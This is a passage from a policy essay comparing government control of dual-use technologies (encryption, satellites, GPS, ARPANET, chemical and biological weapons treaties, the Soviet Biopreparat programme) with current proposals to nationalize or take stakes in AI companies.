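Some of that loss continued long after the rules changed. In 2015, fifteen years after Americans could legally export strong encryption, many web servers still accepted the old export-grade kind so that they could communicate with old software. Attackers could exploit this to break into connections that should have been strong, including those of Americans to whom the limits had never applied. Such attacks affected up to 37% of the secure websites that browsers trusted that year, according to InfoconDB's summary of the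 conference talk *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*.

Export rules and privately held patents both held back encryption in the 1990s. The patents limited who could use the Diffie-Hellman method in the United States until 1997 and RSA until 2000.

### Satellites on the munitions list

While the US government was loosening its controls on encryption, it tightened those on satellites. Investigators had accused two American satellite makers of helping Chinese engineers understand why their rockets had failed, which could also have helped China build missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999. The arms export rules also applied to satellite parts, so a European company that used an American component might need US permission to sell or launch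 the finished satellite.

American manufacturers lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009 because of the change, and 9,000 direct jobs a year, according to estimates by their trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, reported in SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). SpaceNews reported that more than 70% of the companies that answered a survey by the same group said they had lost sales because of the export rules.

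The group was campaigning for looser rules, and companies that had lost sales were probably more likely to answer the survey. Any figure for lost revenue also depends on a guess about what the companies would have sold under the old rules. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Export Controls and the US Defense Industrial Base* treats it as an open question how far the available data can test such claims.

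The timing makes this guess especially difficult. Iridium, which had launched dozens of satellites for mobile phone service, filed for bankruptcy in August 1999, five months after the new rules took effect. Investment in telecommunications collapsed soon afterwards and satellite orders fell, so American manufacturers would have had a few bad years under any export law.

Market share should be a better guide to the effect of American export limits than revenue, because European manufacturers faced the same slump. But estimates of the American loss vary with the starting year and with whether analysts count satellites or add up their value. The industry may sell only 20 or 30 large satellites a year, so a few orders can change the result. European companies were also becoming stronger competitors for reasons unrelated to American law.

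The behavior of those competitors is the best evidence that the rules mattered. The French manufacturer Alcatel began selling satellites that it said contained no controlled American parts, partly so that customers could launch them cheaply on Chinese rockets. Alcatel would have had little reason to avoid those parts if the rules had been harmless.

The United States may have made a similar mistake with Earth-imaging satellites. CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures*, an article prompted by the debate over AI chips, describes how the government relaxed export rules for these satellites but was too cautious in approving sales. Foreign companies then built small satellites that were good enough for many customers.

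Any orders that American companies lost to Europe hurt those companies and perhaps American security, but the losses did not necessarily leave the world with fewer civilian satellites, because customers could still buy communications satellites elsewhere. Manufacturers that lost commercial orders probably came to depend more on the armed forces, which would be a form of steering, although the sales estimates do not show how much.

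In 2012 the Defense Department advised that the government could safely remove most commercial satellites from the munitions list. Congress gave the president authority to move them, and in 2014 the government returned most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's list. Exports to China remained forbidden. The reform's benefit is hard to measure because cheaper rockets and smaller satellites were also transforming the industry.

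### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a strong counterexample to the idea that military control stalls civilian use. The Defense Department began developing it in 1973, largely to guide weapons and troops, and launched the first satellite in 1978. The US armed forces still run the satellites, but drivers, farmers, airlines and phone makers now depend on them.

A GPS receiver works out its position by measuring how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system once it was ready. The US military kept the most accurate signal for itself and later added deliberate errors to the civilian one, a practice called selective availability. These errors could make a civilian receiver wrong by as much as 100 metres.

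Engineers soon found a way around these errors. A receiver at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. The US Coast Guard set up such a service for ships, even though another part of the government had added the errors on purpose. During the 1991 Gulf War, the armed forces had too few military receivers and bought thousands of civilian ones, so they switched the errors off for a time.

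President Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, in May 2000, and civilian receivers became several times more accurate overnight. This made car navigation much more useful, but companies had already been selling civilian receivers for years. As with encryption, the restriction had lowered the quality of civilian use without preventing it.

Military ownership of GPS did little harm to civilian use, partly because one more person using the signal takes nothing away from a soldier, whereas nuclear power stations and bombs competed for the same uranium-235. The government also published the details of the civilian signal, so any company could build a receiver without a security clearance. And probably no one else would have paid for two dozen satellites to broadcast a free signal.

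### Did restricted access delay the internet?

The ARPANET, an early computer network that the Defense Department paid for, is the other famous case of military technology turning civilian. But James Erwin, a lobbyist for a low-tax group, argues in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* that the department delayed the internet "by as much as 17 years" by letting only its own contractors join the network.

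Erwin seems to get his figure by counting from 1966, when work on the ARPANET began, to January 1, 1983, which is often called the internet's birthday. This counts all the time it took to invent the technology as delay. In 1966 there was no network for anyone to join. The first two computers exchanged a message over the ARPANET in October 1969, and Robert Kahn, then at the Defense Department's research agency, and Vint Cerf did not publish their design for linking different networks until 1974.

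Erwin dates the end of the delay to January 1983, when he says a universal language linked the separate networks. That language was TCP/IP, which grew out of Cerf and Kahn's design. The event was the ARPANET's own switch to TCP/IP, ordered by the Defense Department, the agency Erwin blames for the delay.

His argument about the restrictions themselves is stronger. Many universities could not join the ARPANET because they had no defence contracts, and computer scientists resented this. Some built alternatives. Students started Usenet in 1979, and the National Science Foundation, a civilian government agency, began funding CSNET in 1981. With wider access, some of these people might have shared a single network several years earlier.

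But the Defense Department controlled only its own network, and other people were free to build theirs, an option Daniels did not have with his reactor. In the early 1970s officials offered to hand the ARPANET over to the telephone company AT&T, which turned them down. Telenet, a commercial network using similar technology, opened in 1975. IBM and other computer makers sold systems for connecting their own machines, though these often could not communicate with rivals' machines.

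A later restriction, on the National Science Foundation's NSFNET, probably mattered more to business. The foundation built this much larger network in the mid-1980s, and it became the backbone of the American internet. The foundation's rules limited the network to research and education, which largely kept commercial traffic off it until the early 1990s. Companies got around this by building their own connections, and the foundation retired its backbone in 1995. If limits on access delayed the commercial internet, they more likely did so for a few years around 1990, under rules set by a civilian agency.

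## Can strict control suppress the weapon and leave civilian use alone?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled the technology itself, so a company could not own a large reactor for any purpose. Governments can instead forbid only the weapon and leave the materials, plants and knowledge with the people who already have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly takes this approach to reactors. Chemical and biological weapons are a better test of it, because they draw on the same materials and skills as the large industries that make plastics, pesticides, medicines and vaccines. No market economy could have put all those industries under an agency like the Atomic Energy Commission.

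### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, promise never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply.

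The ban on chemical weapons is compatible with a chemical industry because its definition of a weapon depends on what a chemical is for. Under the treaty, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack. A waterworks can therefore legally hold chlorine that would be illegal in a bomb. Because the definition covers every toxic chemical, the ban also applies to any that are invented in the future.

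Inspectors can't observe intentions, so in practice they rely heavily on quantities. They can compare what a plant makes with what its customers could plausibly use. The treaty also sorts chemicals into groups that determine how closely inspectors watch a plant. The strictest controls apply to chemicals that have "little or no use" for permitted purposes, according to a World Trade Organization guide.

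| Group | Chemicals | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past weapons and close relatives | Members may make only small amounts, for research, medicine or protection, and may not send any to non-members |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals with limited commercial use | Declarations and inspections above set amounts, and no trade with non-members |
| Schedule 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Declarations and inspections above higher amounts, and exports to non-members only with a written assurance of peaceful use |
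| Other production facilities | Large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | Declarations and some inspections |

Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how British firms, universities and public bodies supply it with figures for the listed chemicals. The government reports each year's activity to the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end, and declares the next year's planned activity two to three months before that year begins. The OPCW tracks which members have filed, most recently in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

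Inspectors then visit a selection of plants. An OPCW statement in Diplomat Magazine, marking the 3,000th industry inspection, put the rate at 241 a year across more than 80 countries with plants to inspect. Several thousand plants are subject to inspection, so most go years without a visit. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in that country, though no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

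The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapon completely but controls industry lightly compared with the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. A chemical company keeps its plants, patents and customers, and needs no security clearance to work on a new product. It has to file declarations and occasionally admit international inspectors.

### What the chemical ban achieved

According to the OPCW (2023), inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared by July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared munition. Russia had started with roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States with nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, so two countries had owned almost all of it. Both missed the treaty's original deadline of 2007 and the one extension it allowed, to 2012.

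The treaty deserves only part of the credit. In 1985, long before the treaty existed, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old American stock. But the treaty also bound Russia, and it let each side watch the other destroy its weapons.

The civilian chemical industry did not visibly stall under the treaty. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world's capacity to produce chemicals almost doubled between 2000 and 2017, from about 1.2 billion tonnes a year to 2.3 billion. Most of that growth came from Asian demand, especially in China, and would have happened without the treaty. Inspections may still have burdened individual companies.

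The ban's worst failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW supervised the destruction of the 1,300 tonnes that Syria declared, but the attacks continued. The OPCW has blamed the Syrian government for several of them (NDTV, *"Important Milestone": Watchdog Says World's Chemical Weapons Irreversibly Destroyed*, 2023). Its investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

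Chlorine shows the drawback of controlling how a technology is used instead of the technology itself. Syria could legally hold chlorine for treating water, so when its government decided to break its promise not to use it as a weapon, it did not have to build anything. A treaty that controlled chlorine itself would have made this harder, but it would also have restricted access to clean water.

The poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in England in 2018 shows the advantage of a ban based on purpose. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The nerve agent was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Members added the agent's chemical family to the treaty's Schedule 1 list in 2020.

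Four countries remain outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. An AFP report in The Malaysian Insight, *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023), names four members then suspected of hiding stocks: Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria. Syria's new authorities have let inspectors back in since the Assad government fell in December 2024. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a UN official said that at least two of the sites inspectors visited in 2025 may be ones Syria should have declared. Fighting in the region had paused further visits.

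### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

Companies had reason to oppose the treaty. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, warned that inspections thorough enough to verify compliance could expose trade secrets. It called this trade-off unavoidable but thought companies could reduce the risk by preparing in advance. Negotiators also wrote an annex on confidentiality and let plants shield sensitive equipment during the most intrusive inspections.

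The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, supported the treaty anyway. Its members made little or no money from poison gas and did not want the public to associate them with it. A West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, became notorious in 1989 for helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant.

Chemical companies had a stronger reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention because its members would restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. When the Senate was deciding in 1997 whether the United States should join, the industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. Trade groups have an interest in large estimates, but companies in countries that stayed out did stand to lose sales.

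The chemical industry could bargain like this because it was already large when governments wrote the rules. Its representatives advised negotiators and took part in trial inspections, and the treaty's preamble mentions free trade in chemicals as an aim. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to ask Congress for lighter rules. Whether an industry already existed may explain more about the two laws than how dangerous each technology was.

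### A biological ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced the end of the American offensive programme. The government destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted the facilities, some into cancer research laboratories.

Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States, and the two dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

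Much like the later chemical weapons treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention restricts microbes and toxins by purpose. Members may keep them, but only in types and quantities justified for peaceful or protective purposes. The treaty created no organization to check compliance. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new organization called Biopreparat. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas put the whole programme at about 65,000 people, according to a review in Strategic Studies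 Quarterly, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Biopreparat was civilian in name but reported to a directorate of the Soviet defence ministry. The Soviet Union had a large industry that made drugs and food supplements from microbes, which gave the new organization a plausible reason to exist. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2021) gives a staff of 30,000 to 40,000, while *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) gives at least 50,000. Its military role stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

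Exposure did not end the programme quickly. Leitenberg reports that American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to let foreigners into the military sites, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western governments then had more success by paying to convert sites run by Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry, which gave them access to those sites.

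### "Offer one weapon"

The Soviet government made its decision on biological weapons just as the United States was dismantling its own biological weapons programme, so an ordinary threat does not explain the decision well. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the responsibility to the scientist Yuri Ovchinnikov.

Soviet biology was weak in 1970. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the state had suppressed the teaching of genetics for years. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the West in genetic engineering. He advised both the Politburo and the commission overseeing military industry, and he apparently decided that leaders would pay for the new biology if he presented it as a source of weapons. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would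 fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, though nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had been decisive.

One faction in the Soviet defence ministry thought biological weapons were ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the programme since the 1950s, disagreed, and he could cite reports that the Americans had merely moved their work into universities and private companies. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities in ways that helped favoured projects get money. At mandatory briefings, the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still making biological weapons.

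American officials made the lie more believable. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, and after November 1969 they used him to claim that the American programme was continuing in secret. The White House learned of this only in 1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, doubts that the false information affected the Soviet decision. But openness did not reassure the Soviets either. When their health minister toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

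This closely matches the sequence Sagan described for nuclear weapons, in which scientists think up a weapon and then find sponsors for it. It is also some of the best evidence for the steering claim, though it comes from a much stricter monopoly than the AEC. The Soviet state paid for all science, so a biologist who couldn't get state funding for an idea could not take it to a company or a foundation. Ovchinnikov reportedly had little interest in weapons himself, but he proposed them because that was the work the state would fund.

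However, the evidence is seriously incomplete because the decision papers are still secret. The account depends heavily on interviews with Biopreparat scientists who were not cleared to know why their leaders approved the programme, and who may have overrated the influence of the man they knew best.

### What the programme cost Soviet medicine

Davis, a physician who worked on the subject for British intelligence, thinks the programme greatly harmed civilian biology. He writes that Biopreparat recruited a generation of scientists like those building the drug and biotechnology industries elsewhere, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of activity at any of its 52 sites. The defence ministry gave Pasechnik, for example, an unlimited budget to equip a laboratory and hire 400 of the best scientists, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

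The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* gives a very different split, with staff divided roughly evenly between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. The two figures may measure different things, since an antidote can protect soldiers as well as patients. According to the same source, Biopreparat accounted for most Soviet biotechnology production by the 1980s, so it is hard to describe the organization as only a drain on the civilian industry.

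Russia's medical industry did badly afterwards. The US National Research Council's *Biological Science and Biotechnology in Russia* (2006) reports that imports made up about 70% of the Russian drug market by cost, and domestic makers of health products were using less than a quarter of their capacity. Biopreparat's successor company claimed to produce nearly 35% of the country's medical products, but Russian factories mostly made cheap generic drugs.

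The weapons programme is only one possible cause. Lysenko had already crippled Soviet genetics, central planners were poor at turning research into products of any kind, and the economy collapsed in the 1990s. The committee's report lists five companies from Hungary, Slovenia and Croatia among the twenty leading suppliers of drugs in Russia in 2002. Those countries had also been communist but had no Biopreparat, which suggests that planning was not the whole problem. However, they were also more open to Western trade and differed in many other ways.

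It is also unclear whether Soviet biologists would have had more money for medicine if the generals had refused to back the weapons programme. A secret order created Biopreparat in 1971, and in 1974 the government issued a public order to develop biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. Zilinskas thinks the military decision made the civilian one possible. If he is right, the army took most of the talent but also brought modern genetics to the Soviet Union sooner, much as the US Navy sped up the arrival of the power reactor. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

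### Why one ban held better

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What the treaty bans | A purpose | A purpose |
| Who held the civilian technology | Mostly private companies | Companies and universities in the West, the state in the Soviet Union |
| Could outsiders inspect? | Yes, routinely and on demand | No |
| Did armed forces value the weapon? | As secondary to nuclear weapons | The US government said not; Soviet officers disagreed among themselves |
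| What happened | Members destroyed all declared stocks, and a few cheated | The United States disarmed, and the Soviet Union expanded in secret for about 20 years |

Both treaties control what a technology is used for, so that alone cannot explain why the chemical treaty has done better. The obvious difference is inspection, but who owned the factories also mattered. A chemical company that secretly made weapons for its government would have risked its export business and relied on the silence of employees who could quit. The Soviet state owned Biopreparat's factories, employed everyone in them and decided who could travel.

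A sceptic can reply that inspection had little to do with it, because governments gave up these weapons when their armed forces no longer wanted them. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet planner, said that chemical weapons lost their significance once nuclear weapons arrived, and that the Soviet Union kept them mainly to avoid conceding superiority to the United States. The American government justified the 1969 decision partly by saying that biological weapons were not militarily useful. On this view, the treaties only formalised what generals had already decided, and similar treaties are unlikely to work for a technology that generals want.

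The nuclear powers have destroyed their declared chemical weapons and kept their nuclear ones, and the weapons' military value probably played some part in that choice.

But the United States may have exaggerated its low opinion of biological weapons. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret field trials had shown how deadly these weapons could be. It suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that biological weapons, a cheap rival to the atomic bomb, were not worth having. Davis also says the American programme had produced usable weapons.

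The Soviet decision is even harder for the sceptic to explain. Two countries with huge nuclear arsenals considered the same weapon at about the same time, and one abandoned it while the other assigned tens of thousands of people to it. The weapon's military value must therefore have depended partly on who was allowed to argue about it, and very few people in Moscow were. Low military value probably made both bans easier to negotiate, but it did not make the Soviet Union comply.

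Inspectors might not have stopped Biopreparat. Much of the equipment used to make biological weapons can also be used to make vaccines, which is why the Soviet Union chose vaccine production as a cover. Iraq also used a civilian cover, starting a biological programme by 1974 in a nominally civilian organization and later using equipment from vaccine makers. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers in Iraq than any treaty provides, yet Davis reported in 1999 that they still did not know the programme's full extent. They had done better than they realized, since investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no biological weapons stockpile.

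Attempts to add inspections to the biological weapons treaty have so far failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have required declarations and visits, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. American drug companies had been much warier of routine inspections than chemical companies were. In December 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group on strengthening it, including its verification, and hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban and develop a verification system that used AI.

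The treaty still has no inspectorate. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Russia says it has no biological weapons and does no illegal work on them, but Western officials still doubt this. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the three military laboratories at the centre of the dispute were still closed to outsiders, twenty years after the talks about opening them had ended.

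## Who invokes the nuclear precedent in the debate over AI, and for what?

People arguing about AI talk mostly about the bomb, even though the chemical weapons treaty has a better record than the nuclear monopoly of 1946. Gibbons notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, and thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed. Some people cite the Manhattan Project or the AEC to argue that the government should take charge of AI, and others cite the same history to argue that it should stay out.

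### Taking the companies over

In Portside's *There’s Only One Way To Control AI*, a reprint of a 2023 Politico essay, Charles Jennings, a former AI company head, calls for nationalizing the world's most advanced models. He thinks a pause in development would mainly help China, and that leaving AI to the market would be "like Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse". He also argues that Congress can't write rules fast enough and that approval procedures like those for new drugs would shut out small companies. He doesn't expect much from making companies disclose how their systems work either, because he had complete access to the code and data of one image-recognition system and still could not explain how it had matched a photo of a boy with one of the boy's father.

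Under the remaining choice, which Jennings calls the "Truman option", a federal Humane AI Commission would control the leading models, which he likens to nuclear reactors. James Erwin, a critic of the idea, describes it in The Hill as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) model, in which the government owns the infrastructure and companies operate it.

Truman entrusted much of the work on bombs to companies like Westinghouse, and contractors ran the factories of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). An AI version of the AEC might therefore leave today's engineers at today's companies, working for a different customer. Congress also gave the AEC civilian aims, but put defence above them. Jennings wants his commission to secure American leadership in AI, defend the country and spread the benefits, so it would need a rule for which aim comes first.

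In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He cites a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. By his account, regulators would block a model under the bill only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

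When readers took the column for a bailout plan, Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defence. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* had already proposed this, though it called the law "messy". The law probably would not allow such a confiscation. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

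Ackerman concedes that outsiders can't tell whether AI companies are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. If it is fraud, the public would gain little by owning the companies. He also objects that they are embedding themselves in the national security state, but nationalization would hand their models to that state. This part of his plan should alarm anyone who believes that state ownership steers a technology towards military use.

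Other proposals would have the government own AI without seizing a healthy company. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued in 2024 that the government should build and run its own AI systems alongside private ones, partly so that it would not depend on a few firms for national security. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an essay on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's website, proposes that the government wait for the companies to fail and then turn them into national laboratories under democratic control.

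### A project to win a race

The best-known use of the nuclear precedent has little to do with who owns what. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a government programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to get to advanced AI first, as Gibbons recounts. It proposed long-term government contracts with private companies, so it wanted the project's money and urgency without a state monopoly. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department has also posted that AI is "the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

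The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* uses the analogy to argue that the US government should build models far more powerful than companies can yet afford, including some that may be dangerous, to learn what such models can do years before they reach the market. A deliberate government head start of this kind is one of the things critics of the AEC complain about. Whether it would be harmful depends on what the government did with the models after studying them.

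Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the nuclear analogy, including the Manhattan Project framing. She believes a closer look shows that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race. She does not argue that strict control backfires, so she defends none of the four claims about steering, slowing, leakage and comparison. She does find the analogy useful on one point. The heads of a few AI companies decide almost alone whether to release models that could help others do great harm, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone.

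Her comparison is awkward for supporters of nationalization as well as for the companies, because nationalizing the leading models could simply move those decisions from several chief executives to the person who already has sole authority over the warheads.

An essay on the progressive website Common Dreams comes closer to the idea of entrenchment. According to the essay, scientists joined the Manhattan Project to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb, but the German threat had largely faded before the work was finished, and secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. American officials learned only in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then the largest factories were nearly finished, and the project continued. The military programme outlasted its first reason, although this happened under wartime rules and before the AEC existed.

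### Stakes, donations and soft nationalization

Few people in Washington support full nationalization of AI companies, but partial ownership has recently gained many supporters. On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one plan, which Anthropic was staying out of, OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give up a 5% stake.

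On June 18, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies and require them to pay it in stock.

| Proposal | What the government would get | What the owners would get for it | Model or legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jennings, Portside | Control of the most advanced models | Not spelled out | The AEC and wartime factories |
| Ackerman | The AI companies | Nothing | The Defense Production Act |
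| Sanders | Half the stock of the largest companies, with votes and board seats | Nothing | The oil funds of Norway and Alaska |
| Altman, as Moon reports | 5% of each leading company | Nothing | A sovereign wealth fund |

Bernie Sanders argues for public ownership of AI companies without drawing on the nuclear precedent. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the companies built their models from books, songs, code and conversations that belong to everybody, so everybody should share the proceeds, as Norwegians share their oil money. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and paying out 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or slightly more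 than $1,000 for each American.

The press release adds that if AI stocks fell, the companies would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but they would still lose value, and the yearly payments would shrink. This conflicts with Sanders's other aim of giving the public the power to slow AI down, because a commission that did so would reduce everyone's yearly payment. Critics of the AEC saw a similar conflict in its duty to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

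*Soft nationalization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the government will never run a single consolidated AI project and will instead extend its control piece by piece. With more than $1 trillion of private money and tens of thousands of people involved, the industry looks nothing like nuclear research in the 1940s. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that this gradual extension of control has begun. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report to the government, and in early 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the same law against Anthropic. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Altman, who has also thought about a government takeover, as saying that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

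### Did the AEC cost Americans free electricity?

Among the objectors, Erwin relies most directly on nuclear history. He calls the AEC "a cautionary tale against nationalization" and says that it put weapons ahead of electricity, and that electricity could otherwise have become almost free. He defends the steering claim, the slowing claim and the comparison, since he thinks the market would have done better, but he does not discuss leakage.

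He is right about the AEC's priorities, as its early accounts show, but his claim about price is wrong. French households still pay for electricity, even though reactors came to supply most of it. Suppose a one-gigawatt reactor costs $5 billion to build and its owner repays the money over 40 years at 5% interest. The repayments are about $290 million a year. If the reactor runs 90% of the time, it produces 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so construction alone adds 3.7 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. At $1,000 per kilowatt, roughly what the cheapest American plants of the 1960s cost, it would add 0.7 cents. Staff, fuel, repairs and power lines would cost extra.

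The promise of nearly free power came from the AEC, the agency Erwin blames. In 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told an audience of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The AEC's scientific advisers had been much more pessimistic in 1947, and their forecast proved more accurate.

Erwin's account of the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also has problems. He says that the AEC's environmental record had discredited nuclear energy by the 1970s, and that the new commission corrected the AEC's failings and allowed most of today's plants to be built. But utilities had already ordered, under the AEC, the plants that the new commission allowed to open in its first 15 years. He is right that since 1990 the country has closed more reactors than it has opened.

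Erwin's evidence on bomb tests is better. The AEC exploded bombs in the Nevada desert while telling people nearby they were safe, and its hydrogen bomb tests at Bikini left some neighbouring islands unfit to live on. An agency that makes a weapon is a poor judge of the danger from testing it. Erwin weakens this point by suggesting that fallout may have caused John Wayne's cancer. Nobody can establish that it did, and Wayne was a very heavy smoker.

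Erwin also tells the story of Samuel Langley, whose government-funded aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wright brothers flew. The story shows that a subsidized project can lose to a cheap private one, but it isn't evidence about state control, because no law stopped the Wrights from trying. Daniels's position was very different, because his small power reactor depended on the AEC's uranium. Erwin also blames the state for denying Americans cheap nuclear energy, but a few paragraphs later he ends his essay by listing "cheap nuclear energy" among the things they would never have enjoyed if they had relied on the state, which implies that they did enjoy it.

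### Objections that leave out the bomb

Adam Thierer argues against nationalizing AI companies without mentioning the AEC or nuclear weapons, in a June 2026 piece published with R Street, a free-market think tank. He objects both to "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies outright, and to "soft" versions such as equity stakes. He argues that markets find good ideas by letting many firms try and fail, whereas officials would have to choose the winners in advance, and companies would then compete to please the officials.

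Thierer's main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board in the 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it. Thierer adds that government ownership would weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech, because a government with a say in an AI company could influence the output of the company's models. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

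Thierer defends the slowing claim and the comparison. He does not address whether a state monopoly would turn AI into a weapon, and his argument does not depend on it, because if he is right about capture and stagnation, nationalization is a bad idea even for a technology with no military use. But we can learn little from his argument about a technology whose unrestricted use might kill large numbers of people, since the harm the Civil Aeronautics Board could do was limited to making flying expensive.

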